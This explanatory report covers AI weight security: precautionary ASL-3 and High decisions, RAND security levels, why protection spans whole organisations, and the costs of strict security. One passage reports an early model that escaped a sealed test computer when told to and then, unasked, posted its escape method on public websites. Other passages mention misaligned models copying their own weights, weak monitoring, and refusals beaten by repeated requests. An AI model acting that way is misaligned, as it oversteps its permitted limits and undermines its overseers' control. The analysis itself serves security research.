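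In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 security and noted that many of the measures were already in place. It applied the standard in May 2025, so it had a plan at least seven months in advance.

Tests of the new model, Claude Opus 4, were inconclusive. The model clearly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so the company launched it under that standard and kept testing. Anthropic reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if the extra protection proved unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, stayed under ASL-2.

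Anthropic has never published a firm answer on whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. In April 2026, it assessed a much stronger model against a similar threshold and still found it hard to be confident whether a model passes. If Anthropic had waited in 2025 for proof that ASL-3 was needed, it might have kept several generations of increasingly capable models under ASL-2. It later described the precaution's burden on its operations as reasonable.

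But the company could still change what the standard required. On 14 May 2025, days before the launch, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic cited its threat models, but the timing makes it harder to tell whether the company had raised its security to meet the standard or lowered the standard to fit its security. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised the company for changing an earlier commitment. The policy's changelog records one such change from March 2025, when Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

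### OpenAI's precautionary "High" label

OpenAI has made similar choices under its own framework.

| Date | Model | Field | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning version | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High, as a precaution |
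| August 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it |

In the first three cases, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. But in June 2025 it had announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and ChatGPT agent followed a month later. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.3-Codex followed two months later. One or two months is enough time to finish controls that are nearly ready, but not to build new ones from scratch.

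The label affected the weights as well as the product, because it brought in OpenAI's High security controls.

OpenAI could not use the same precaution for gpt-oss-120b because it planned to publish the model's weights. Instead, it fine-tuned a copy as an attacker might and concluded that even this version did not reach High capability. A developer that is unsure whether a model reaches that level can add protection if it keeps the weights secret, but it has to decide before publishing them.

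Astra's test results came only six months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. The precautionary label had led OpenAI to protect its models somewhat better than the evidence required, but the company still had not written its security standard for Critical when it needed one for Astra.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for AI research than with the one for biological weapons. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower research threshold.

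If Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic maintained that the model had not crossed it, but published the promised sabotage report anyway. As with Opus 4, Anthropic did more than it had concluded was necessary. Doing so is much harder when it requires a new data centre than when it requires a written report, which is fairly easy to produce.

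Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made the threshold harder still to judge. Its automated research tasks no longer helped, because the model did too well on them to show that it fell short. Anthropic relied on other evidence:

- In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold.
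- Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.
- On Anthropic's own index of general ability, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison began. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it could not publish the details.

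Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The index is also a late signal. Any help that AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from older models, so Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show up only in its successors, months after its weights first existed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had made its February statement only five months before that date and had since rewritten the threshold, most recently on 8 July, so the two judgements don't concern exactly the same threshold. Still, some of the SL4 measures that Anthropic recommends for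 such models take years to build. A developer that started building them when crossing the threshold first became hard to rule out would have started far too late.

### Why Anthropic stopped listing controls

Two weeks after the February statement, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0 and gave up on specifying controls for future safety levels. The 2023 version had defined the first levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because Anthropic hoped to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. In October 2024, Anthropic then replaced the detailed list of ASL-3 measures with a description of what the protections had to achieve.

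The new policy calls for a strong argument from a developer that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make particular attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel biological weapons, the argument has to cover well-resourced groups. Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough.

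Anthropic gave more practical reasons when it announced the change. It said the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, and that a single company might be unable to build the protections for the highest levels, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Concern about less careful competitors also contributed to the decision.

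The new policy also no longer halts work automatically when a model crosses a threshold. That should ease the pressure Karnofsky described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but it also means a bad assessment has fewer consequences.

A list of security controls is much more useful for planning than a requirement to argue that the weights are secure. In January, the hypothetical company can use a list to order machines and a building, but it can't work out what to order from a requirement to argue convincingly, 14 months later, that a well-funded group could not steal the weights. There is also a good case for requiring an argument instead of a list, because attack methods change and a company can install every control on an old list and still be easy to steal from.

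Anthropic's experience also supports setting specific requirements. ASL-3 was the highest level it had defined in any detail, and it reached that level. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. The new policy relies instead on public goals, and the company grades its own progress towards them. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. By 2 April 2026, about five weeks later, Anthropic had launched them and set more detailed goals. It is easy to verify that the projects were launched, but this does not show how hard the weights are to steal.

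GovAI feared that the change would set a bad example for other companies. Anthropic acknowledged another weakness, that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, in one of the first outside reviews, and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic's policy lets reviewers publish such disagreements but leaves decisions about a model to the company.

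### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, the day the policy took effect.

Early signs in training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The leap in hacking ability showed up in testing, when the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic mentions no forecast of this leap in its account of the release decision.

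One reason is probably that nobody was aiming for hacking skill. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A developer that watches only the abilities it is trying to improve would miss such a gain.

How sudden the gain looks depends on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, the score rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, a large improvement but not a shocking one. The gain looked more sudden in writing exploits for the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a test based on the same flaws, though the test left out some of the browser's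 usual defences.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at developing exploits as a step change and a main reason for the limited release. In internal testing, Anthropic was most worried that the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

Outsiders saw a less abrupt change. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, and Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This suggests Anthropic's lead was short. But it is little help in predicting what would happen if someone stole either model, because both companies kept their weights secret.

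Six weeks after it began using Mythos internally, Anthropic gave access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy did not require this decision. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, still had no threshold for cyber ability, so even a leap this large would not by itself require stronger protection of the model's weights.

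The system card covers who may use the model in much more detail than who might steal it. In its discussion of biological weapons, Anthropic mentions security controls that reduce the risk of theft, and judges its protections as a whole to be at least as strong as ASL-3. But ASL-3 security was not designed to stop a state that specifically targets the company, and an intelligence agency would want a model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Limiting the number of customers does not help prevent that kind of theft. Anthropic's security for this model was probably too weak, unless it had gone well beyond ASL-3 without saying so.

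A model that is good at hacking can also threaten security from inside. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of such a model to escape from a sealed-off computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, gaining broad internet access, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, so the escape did not expose them.

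Anthropic also admitted that, late in its testing, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model. The results soon went out of date. In April, Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint, which AISI tested a month later, completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, including one that no model had finished before.

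### Would anyone notice a rise in risk?

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Mythos Preview supports his doubt, since testing revealed its leap in hacking only once the model existed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

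That assessment concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The conclusion therefore holds only while those abilities stay limited, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

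They also saw examples that are missing from the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring matters for weight security because it is one way to catch a misaligned model, which could use access to internal systems to help copy its own weights.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

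METR had much more access for its November work on automated research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. With that evidence redacted, outside review gives the public a second opinion but no way to check it. Even people who had seen the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

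### What the record leaves out

These cases come from two companies over about 18 months, and most public information about them comes from the companies themselves. Astra is the clearest example of too little security, because OpenAI decided partway through development that the model needed stronger controls than it had. Nobody has shown publicly whether Opus 4 or the models that OpenAI treated as High needed the extra protection, so we can't calculate how often the precautions were right.

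The record probably also makes developers look more cautious than they are. Companies have good reason to announce stronger security. A decision to leave a model at a lower security level, as with Claude Sonnet 4, attracts little attention, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to challenge it.

We can't judge the decisions by counting thefts either, because developers can report only the thefts they discover. A spy who copied the weights of Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 could still be undetected at the end of 2026.

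## Why does weight security cover a whole organization and not a single training run?

An undetected spy also threatens models that a company has not yet trained. The hypothetical company might prefer to secure each training run separately, with SL3 for a run that looks harmless and SL4 for one that doesn't. But its runs share machines, accounts, suppliers and staff, and most ways of stealing weights start with one of these. A strictly isolated system can protect one model better than the rest, but it works much better for finished models than for models in training.

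### What training runs have in common

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US government's standards agency, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the chips, and the storage zone holds the data and models. Users come in through the access zone, and administrators monitor and control the machines from the management zone. Training runs in the same data centre normally each use all four zones, so an intruder who gained control of the management zone during one run would not have to break in again for the next.

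Wiping the machines between runs may not remove an intruder. Each server has a small extra processor that runs independently of the main operating system and lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in such low-level components can survive a fresh installation of the operating system, and even new disks. The next user of a chip may also be able to read data left over from the previous job if nobody clears the chip's memory.

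State hackers are patient enough to benefit from this. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years.

As an invented example, suppose a company has a 20% chance of letting in an intruder during a lightly protected run, and a 5% chance each month of discovering one who got in. The intruder would have a 54% chance (0.95^12) of still being there after a year. A run starting then would have an 11% chance (20% × 54%) of beginning with an intruder already inside, even if the company had raised its outer defences to SL4 in the meantime.

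The company can lower that figure by searching for intruders before it starts the more dangerous run. At SL3 and above, RAND recommends frequent searches for signs of a break-in and regular comparisons of each system with a known clean configuration. New internal barriers could also stop an intruder from getting further. But a company that was at SL3 during the first run had defences designed to stop criminals and disgruntled employees, so it has little reason to trust that it would find a leading state's best hackers.

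### Attacks on the organisation and attacks on one model

RAND sorts its 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. Most of them target something that the whole company uses.

| Category | Methods | What the attacker goes after |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software and devices across the company |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Staff accounts and passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | The system that checks who may log in |
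| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Badly configured systems, alternative logins, or a less secure copy of a model |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Machine-learning software, or the answers of one model |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Cables, stray signals and isolated networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Buildings and machines |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers of software, equipment and services |
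| Human intelligence | 5 | Employees, job applicants and people with influence over the company |

On this reading, only three of the 38 attack methods target one particular model: looking for a less secure copy of its weights, trying to reconstruct the weights by sending the model many questions, and training a new model on its answers. The other 35 give an attacker a way into the company, and from there to whichever weights are most valuable.

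Attackers trying to steal weights may start with a system far removed from them. RAND describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. A company that checked only the systems used for one training run would have missed that computer.

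Strong protection in one category also doesn't make up for a weakness in another. If the hypothetical company encrypted its storage perfectly but hired a spy as an administrator, the spy could still use legitimate access to reach the weights.

### Checkpoints, copies and partners

A training run also produces many files that need protection besides the finished weights. In the largest AI data centres, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so developers have to save checkpoints often. If the company saved one every three hours during its 100-day run, it would create 800. It would probably delete most of them, but a thief needs only one of the later ones.

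Researchers make further copies for their experiments. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own computers, though she expected this to become less common. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, and from SL3 it also recommends managing all storage centrally. The company has to enforce these rules on every computer that could hold a copy, including those of people who work on other projects.

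Distilled models also need protection, because they may learn some of a dangerous model's abilities from its answers, and their smaller files are easier to steal. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, therefore lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect. It also lists the inputs, because an attacker could use them to plant a hidden fault in the model.

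Some copies of the weights are outside the company. Cloud providers may run the model for customers, and security then also depends on their staff and suppliers. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standard even in a partner's data centre with different safeguards. IAPS expects developers to build many data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

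Training can be spread over several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept the traffic on these connections.

### Research methods are harder to contain

A rival may not need to steal a model's weights if it can steal the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the protection of these "algorithmic insights", cite evidence that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of progress could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute. It would still need chips and data, but it would have its own weights, which the original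 developer's security could not protect.

These insights are much harder to keep in one place than weights. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain these insights, again in nine categories. The experts they consulted thought that attacks exploiting people or careless handling of information were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

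The report matches five insight security levels to the same five classes of attacker:

- The first two levels mostly consist of good ordinary security, which many leading developers may already have.
- The third adds formal classification of information, separate network segments, and programmes to detect insider threats.
- The fourth and fifth may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government help.

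The main principle at the higher security levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. A single run is difficult to isolate in this way, because researchers use what they learned in one run to design the next and discuss problems with colleagues on other projects.

A developer may choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their levels on top of weight security, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. But a company that thinks attackers are mainly after its weights could reasonably protect them at level 4 and its insights at level 2. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* also uses separate scales for the two. Dividing protection by type of asset makes more sense than dividing it by run, because a useful training method stays valuable after the run ends.

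### Staff, devices and suppliers

Many of the weight security measures in RAND's report have little to do with any particular weights. The table counts the new measures at each level in the report's summary lists, except the few that change how the model behaves.

| Level | New measures for the weights and the places that hold them | New measures for networks, devices, staff, suppliers, testing and company policy |
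|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 5 | 21 |
| SL2 | 8 | 30 |
| SL3 | 17 | 21 |
| SL4 | 12 | 27 |
| SL5 | 10 | 6 |

The count is only a rough guide, because a password rule and a new building each count as one measure. Still, up to SL4 the company-wide measures outnumber the others by more than two to one. SL5 is the exception because its new measures mostly isolate the weights.

Most of the company-wide measures can't start and stop with a run. The *SL5 Standard*, for example, sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and calls for repeat checks on employees every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level. Even the shortest interval is almost four times as long as the company's 100-day run. For the two highest levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The task force doubts that private vetting is enough against the most capable states and suggests companies may need the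 government's help.

Software is equally hard to separate by training run. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious component into PyTorch's supply chain. Developers throughout the industry use PyTorch to train models. A company that loaded the component for a small experiment could have exposed the machines it planned to use for its next big model. To prevent this, the company would have to check the software for the small experiment as carefully as the software for the big run.

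Chips take the longest to change. The *SL5 Standard* calls for AI chips that can keep data hidden from the rest of the server, even if an attacker controls that server. Manufacturers have to design these features into the chip before production, and developing them takes years. If a forecast becomes more worrying in September, the hypothetical company can't add them then.

Anthropic estimated in its 2025 policy that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. That would be 100 to 200 people in a company of 2,000. They need time to learn the company's systems, so it makes little sense to hire them for one run and let them go afterwards. ASL-3 did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, so SL4 would presumably need a larger team.

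### How long the higher levels take to reach

Published estimates of how long it takes to strengthen security are mostly about SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart said the task force aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, but argued that the work needed to happen in one to two. The 2026 draft standard aims for 2028 or 2029, and warns that developers must start now because they cannot add the slowest measures at short notice. The target date is therefore no earlier than it was in 2025, and may be a year later.

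Other estimates are similar. Nevo wrote that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and proposed a two-to-three-year government programme. According to the blog ailabwatch, reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. They could do that only if they had already prepared the buildings, chips and staff. The institute, which hosts the task force, thinks that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research. The task force considers a developer approaching that point a primary user of SL5.

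All of these figures are goals or judgements, since nobody has yet finished an SL5 training facility. There seems to be no comparable estimate for SL3 or SL4. The closest evidence for SL3 is the seven months or more between Anthropic's plan for ASL-3 and its adoption of the standard. A company starting from SL2 would probably take longer, because Anthropic already had many of the measures in place. SL4 may require a company to change how it sets up its data centres, which suggests it takes years unless the company can adapt an existing building.

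Developers also lack a finished standard to build to. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop with talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the task force's SL5 standard, and a government framework for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). In 2024, RAND advised organisations to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. It made an exception for organisations that need to move up several levels within a few years, advising them to start the slow parts of the higher levels while they are still completing the lower ones.

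### Can an isolated network protect one model?

Shared machines and staff weaken the case for protecting runs separately, but a company can still build a separate system for its most dangerous model and let everyone else work under lighter rules. The *SL5 Standard* takes this approach. It places the most dangerous models in "Weight Enclaves", small groups of machines inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Less risky models and most research experiments stay outside the enclaves.

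A hardware limit on outgoing data makes it much harder to steal weights from an enclave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second. A thief who could use the entire connection without anyone noticing would need 231 days to copy them. At about four bytes per token, the same connection could carry 25,000 tokens of answers per second, which is plenty for several hundred researchers but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

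RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes the idea further with a design for SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design strictly separates parts of the system and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND argues that developers can build such facilities today with proven technology. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new design covers a much narrower use, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed into the building. RAND therefore recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

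Training is harder to isolate. Researchers change their code constantly, bring in new data and use thousands of chips at once. In the task force's enclaves, researchers could not write and run code interactively, and would have to get every program tested and signed before running it. Each enclave must also fit inside one building. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. The task force admits that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

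If the company gives its dangerous run a separate cluster but keeps the same login system, someone who steals an administrator's password can reach both clusters. To be effective, the isolated system needs its own accounts and administrators, machines the company has checked for hidden code, and strict control over what enters and leaves. It still depends on chip makers and on people the company has hired, so the company still has to vet those people and check its supply chain.

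Isolation therefore works best for a finished model with few users and software that rarely changes. It could also protect a training run if the company set aside an entire secure data centre for it. But the company would be unlikely to build one only for 100 days of training. It would use the data centre for the next run too, so it would have to choose the security with both runs in mind.

### Planning for several runs

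A company should base the requirements for a shared security system on the most capable model it expects to train or store there during the system's life. Basing them only on a forecast for the next run can lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose the hypothetical company plans a run every September. It estimates a 15% chance that the first model will need SL4, as in the earlier forecast, and higher chances for the next two. Suppose also that the slow SL4 measures take two years. If the company starts them this January, it will finish in January of year 3.

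| Start of run | Chance that the model needs SL4 | Are the slow measures ready? |
|---|---|---|
| September of year 1 | 15% | No |
| September of year 2 | 40% | No, they are four months late |
| September of year 3 | 70% | Yes |

This January's decision about the building can't help the first run and comes slightly too late for the second, so it mainly determines how well the company can protect the third. The chance that at least one of the three models will need SL4 is no lower than 70%, and would be 85% if the three were independent. The 15% figure is therefore the wrong one to use for the building, although it still matters for quicker measures such as restricting access to the first model.

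Attackers will probably also try harder as the models improve. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, notes that data centres for advanced training hold weights, private algorithms and training data in one place, and predicts that the threat to them will grow with the models' abilities. For example, a data centre that first attracts criminals may attract intelligence agencies two years later.

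Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach, but the company can partly avoid this problem by separating preparation from activation, as the SL5 Task Force proposes. If it builds the slow parts early, it can leave the strictest rules for staff switched off until a forecast suggests they are needed. If activation takes six months, a decision in January would take effect in July, two months before the next run. The company could then use its forecast for a single run to decide when to switch on those rules, but only because it had planned the slow parts with several runs in mind.

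A company should be slower to lift strict security measures than to impose them. If a dangerous model's weights are still in storage when training begins on a less capable model, relaxing the rules for the new run would also expose the old model. The company would first have to delete those weights or move them to a system that kept the stricter protection.

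## What does too much security cost, and what does too little?

The hypothetical company could skip much of this forecasting and testing by protecting every model at SL4, but it would pay for protection that many of its models didn't need. Developers have published few figures on the burden of that extra protection. The best measurements are of the burden from encryption. The evidence on how security slows research comes mostly from informed opinion and from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

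### Encryption, idle chips and staff

Confidential computing hides data even from someone who controls the server, which is the kind of protection the *SL5 Standard* calls for AI chips to have built in. It encrypts data passing between the server's main processor and its AI chips and, on newer systems, between the chips themselves.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of the same models with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a single H100, an older chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes another test on one H100.

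| Source | Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering questions, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering questions, badly configured | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | Answering questions | 12–21% more capacity for the same output |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Answering questions | Under 10%, and less with larger batches |

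Encryption slows the instructions and data going in and out of a chip but hardly affects the arithmetic inside it, so programs that communicate a lot lose the most speed. On a single chip, Asad and Grunseid cut a loss of 35–39% to under 1%, mainly by sending instructions in one bundle instead of one at a time. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. Wang and colleagues advise anyone with a similar single-chip system to start by reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

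If the company's 100-day run used 22,500 H100s at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $108 million. Encryption that slowed training by 10–13% would add 10 to 15 days and about $11 million to $16 million. The real cost could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server and did not measure traffic between servers. Engineers would also lose some tools for finding out why a program is slow, because those tools could leak protected data.

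Pausing a run is similarly expensive. If the company left its chips idle for two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, it would lose about $15 million. Security staff would probably cost more than either. Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 security would take 5–10% of employees. At a company with 2,000 employees, each costing an assumed $400,000 a year, those staff would cost $40 million to $80 million a year.

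### How much does strict security slow research?

*Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, predicts that under strict security researchers would need to wait for approval before many experiments and could discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues. They might also be unable to take large amounts of data out of the secure system or to use the newest model to speed up their own work. Losing access to the newest model would slow their work more as models improved. These are one person's predictions, and the author thinks developers of such dangerous technology should accept the drawbacks anyway.

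The burden of security probably rises steeply at the highest levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels of their scheme for protecting research methods to impose very little burden, but think the top two would probably change how a whole organisation works. They also expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for methods than for model weights, because methods are harder to keep in one place.

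The evidence from biology is closer to a measurement. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people and killed five. The United States then tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens, requiring laboratories to register and the government to vet everyone with access. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes a study in which Dias and colleagues counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after the new laws.

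| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, not covered by the rules | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues reported that the cost of the regulated research rose two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. Relative to that bacterium, the cost per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

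Security rules probably don't explain all of the remaining increase. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the rising price of laboratory animals. Funding also grew after the attacks, and a sudden increase may produce fewer papers per dollar. The company therefore can't use these figures to predict how much SL4 would slow its own work, but they suggest the loss could be far larger than the few per cent it might lose to encryption.

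In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had to spend research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to work with others. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

### Lost recruits and outside researchers

Strict vetting could also reduce the number of people a company can hire. Thiergart said in 2025 that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies were not US citizens, and that government clearances took too long for the industry. She also thought it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to remote data centres. Her comments were informal impressions, and there seem to be no published figures on how many recruits AI companies have lost because of security rules.

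The laws regulating pathogen research had more mixed effects. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up the regulated research rather than comply. But Dias and colleagues also found that new scientists entered the field after the laws passed, though many did not stay.

Tight security may hinder safety research more than other work. The Apollo Research post argues that much of this research consists of experimenting on the most capable model available, which a company would restrict most tightly. Outsiders would probably have even more trouble getting access than employees would. Some outsiders, including a team mentioned in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, need the weights themselves. A company could let outsiders run approved experiments inside its secure system, but they would face the same delays and limits as its staff.

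### Secrecy and concentrated power

Strict security also has drawbacks for society. The fewer people who can examine a model, the harder it is for outsiders to check a developer's claims about it. The public already has this problem with METR's heavily redacted November review of Anthropic.

High security could also reduce the number of organisations able to build advanced AI. Much of the cost of a secure building or a vetting programme is fixed, so a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. Companies may need government help to reach the highest levels of security, which would give the government more influence over them.

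The Apollo Research post describes a more extreme outcome. Its author thinks that if several groups were within about a year of building human-level AI, the US government would most likely start its own project or join forces with one company, then stop everyone else it could from advancing the technology. The author sees no other likely way, short of a crippling war, to keep such systems from spreading. But one government and perhaps one company would then control the most powerful AI, and few outsiders could see what they did with it.

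Tight rules don't always concentrate a field in fewer institutions. Dias and colleagues found that more institutions took part in the regulated pathogen research after the new laws, although the extra funding may explain this. Poor security can also concentrate power, if it lets an authoritarian government steal a model.

Developers that want to keep a model at SL4 also can't publish its weights. Mozilla, which favours open models, describes what people do with AI systems they control in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). For example, a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Such projects don't need a model that could help someone build a weapon, so strict security does them little harm unless developers apply it to harmless models too.

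### What a thief gains

The most immediate danger from stolen weights is misuse without safeguards. Models with public weights suggest how little protection refusals provide. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Such models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights are not public.

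A rival company or state could also learn some of the developer's methods from the weights, which could shrink the developer's research lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the spread of such methods could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. Thiergart adds that someone who knows a company's methods can sabotage its work more effectively.

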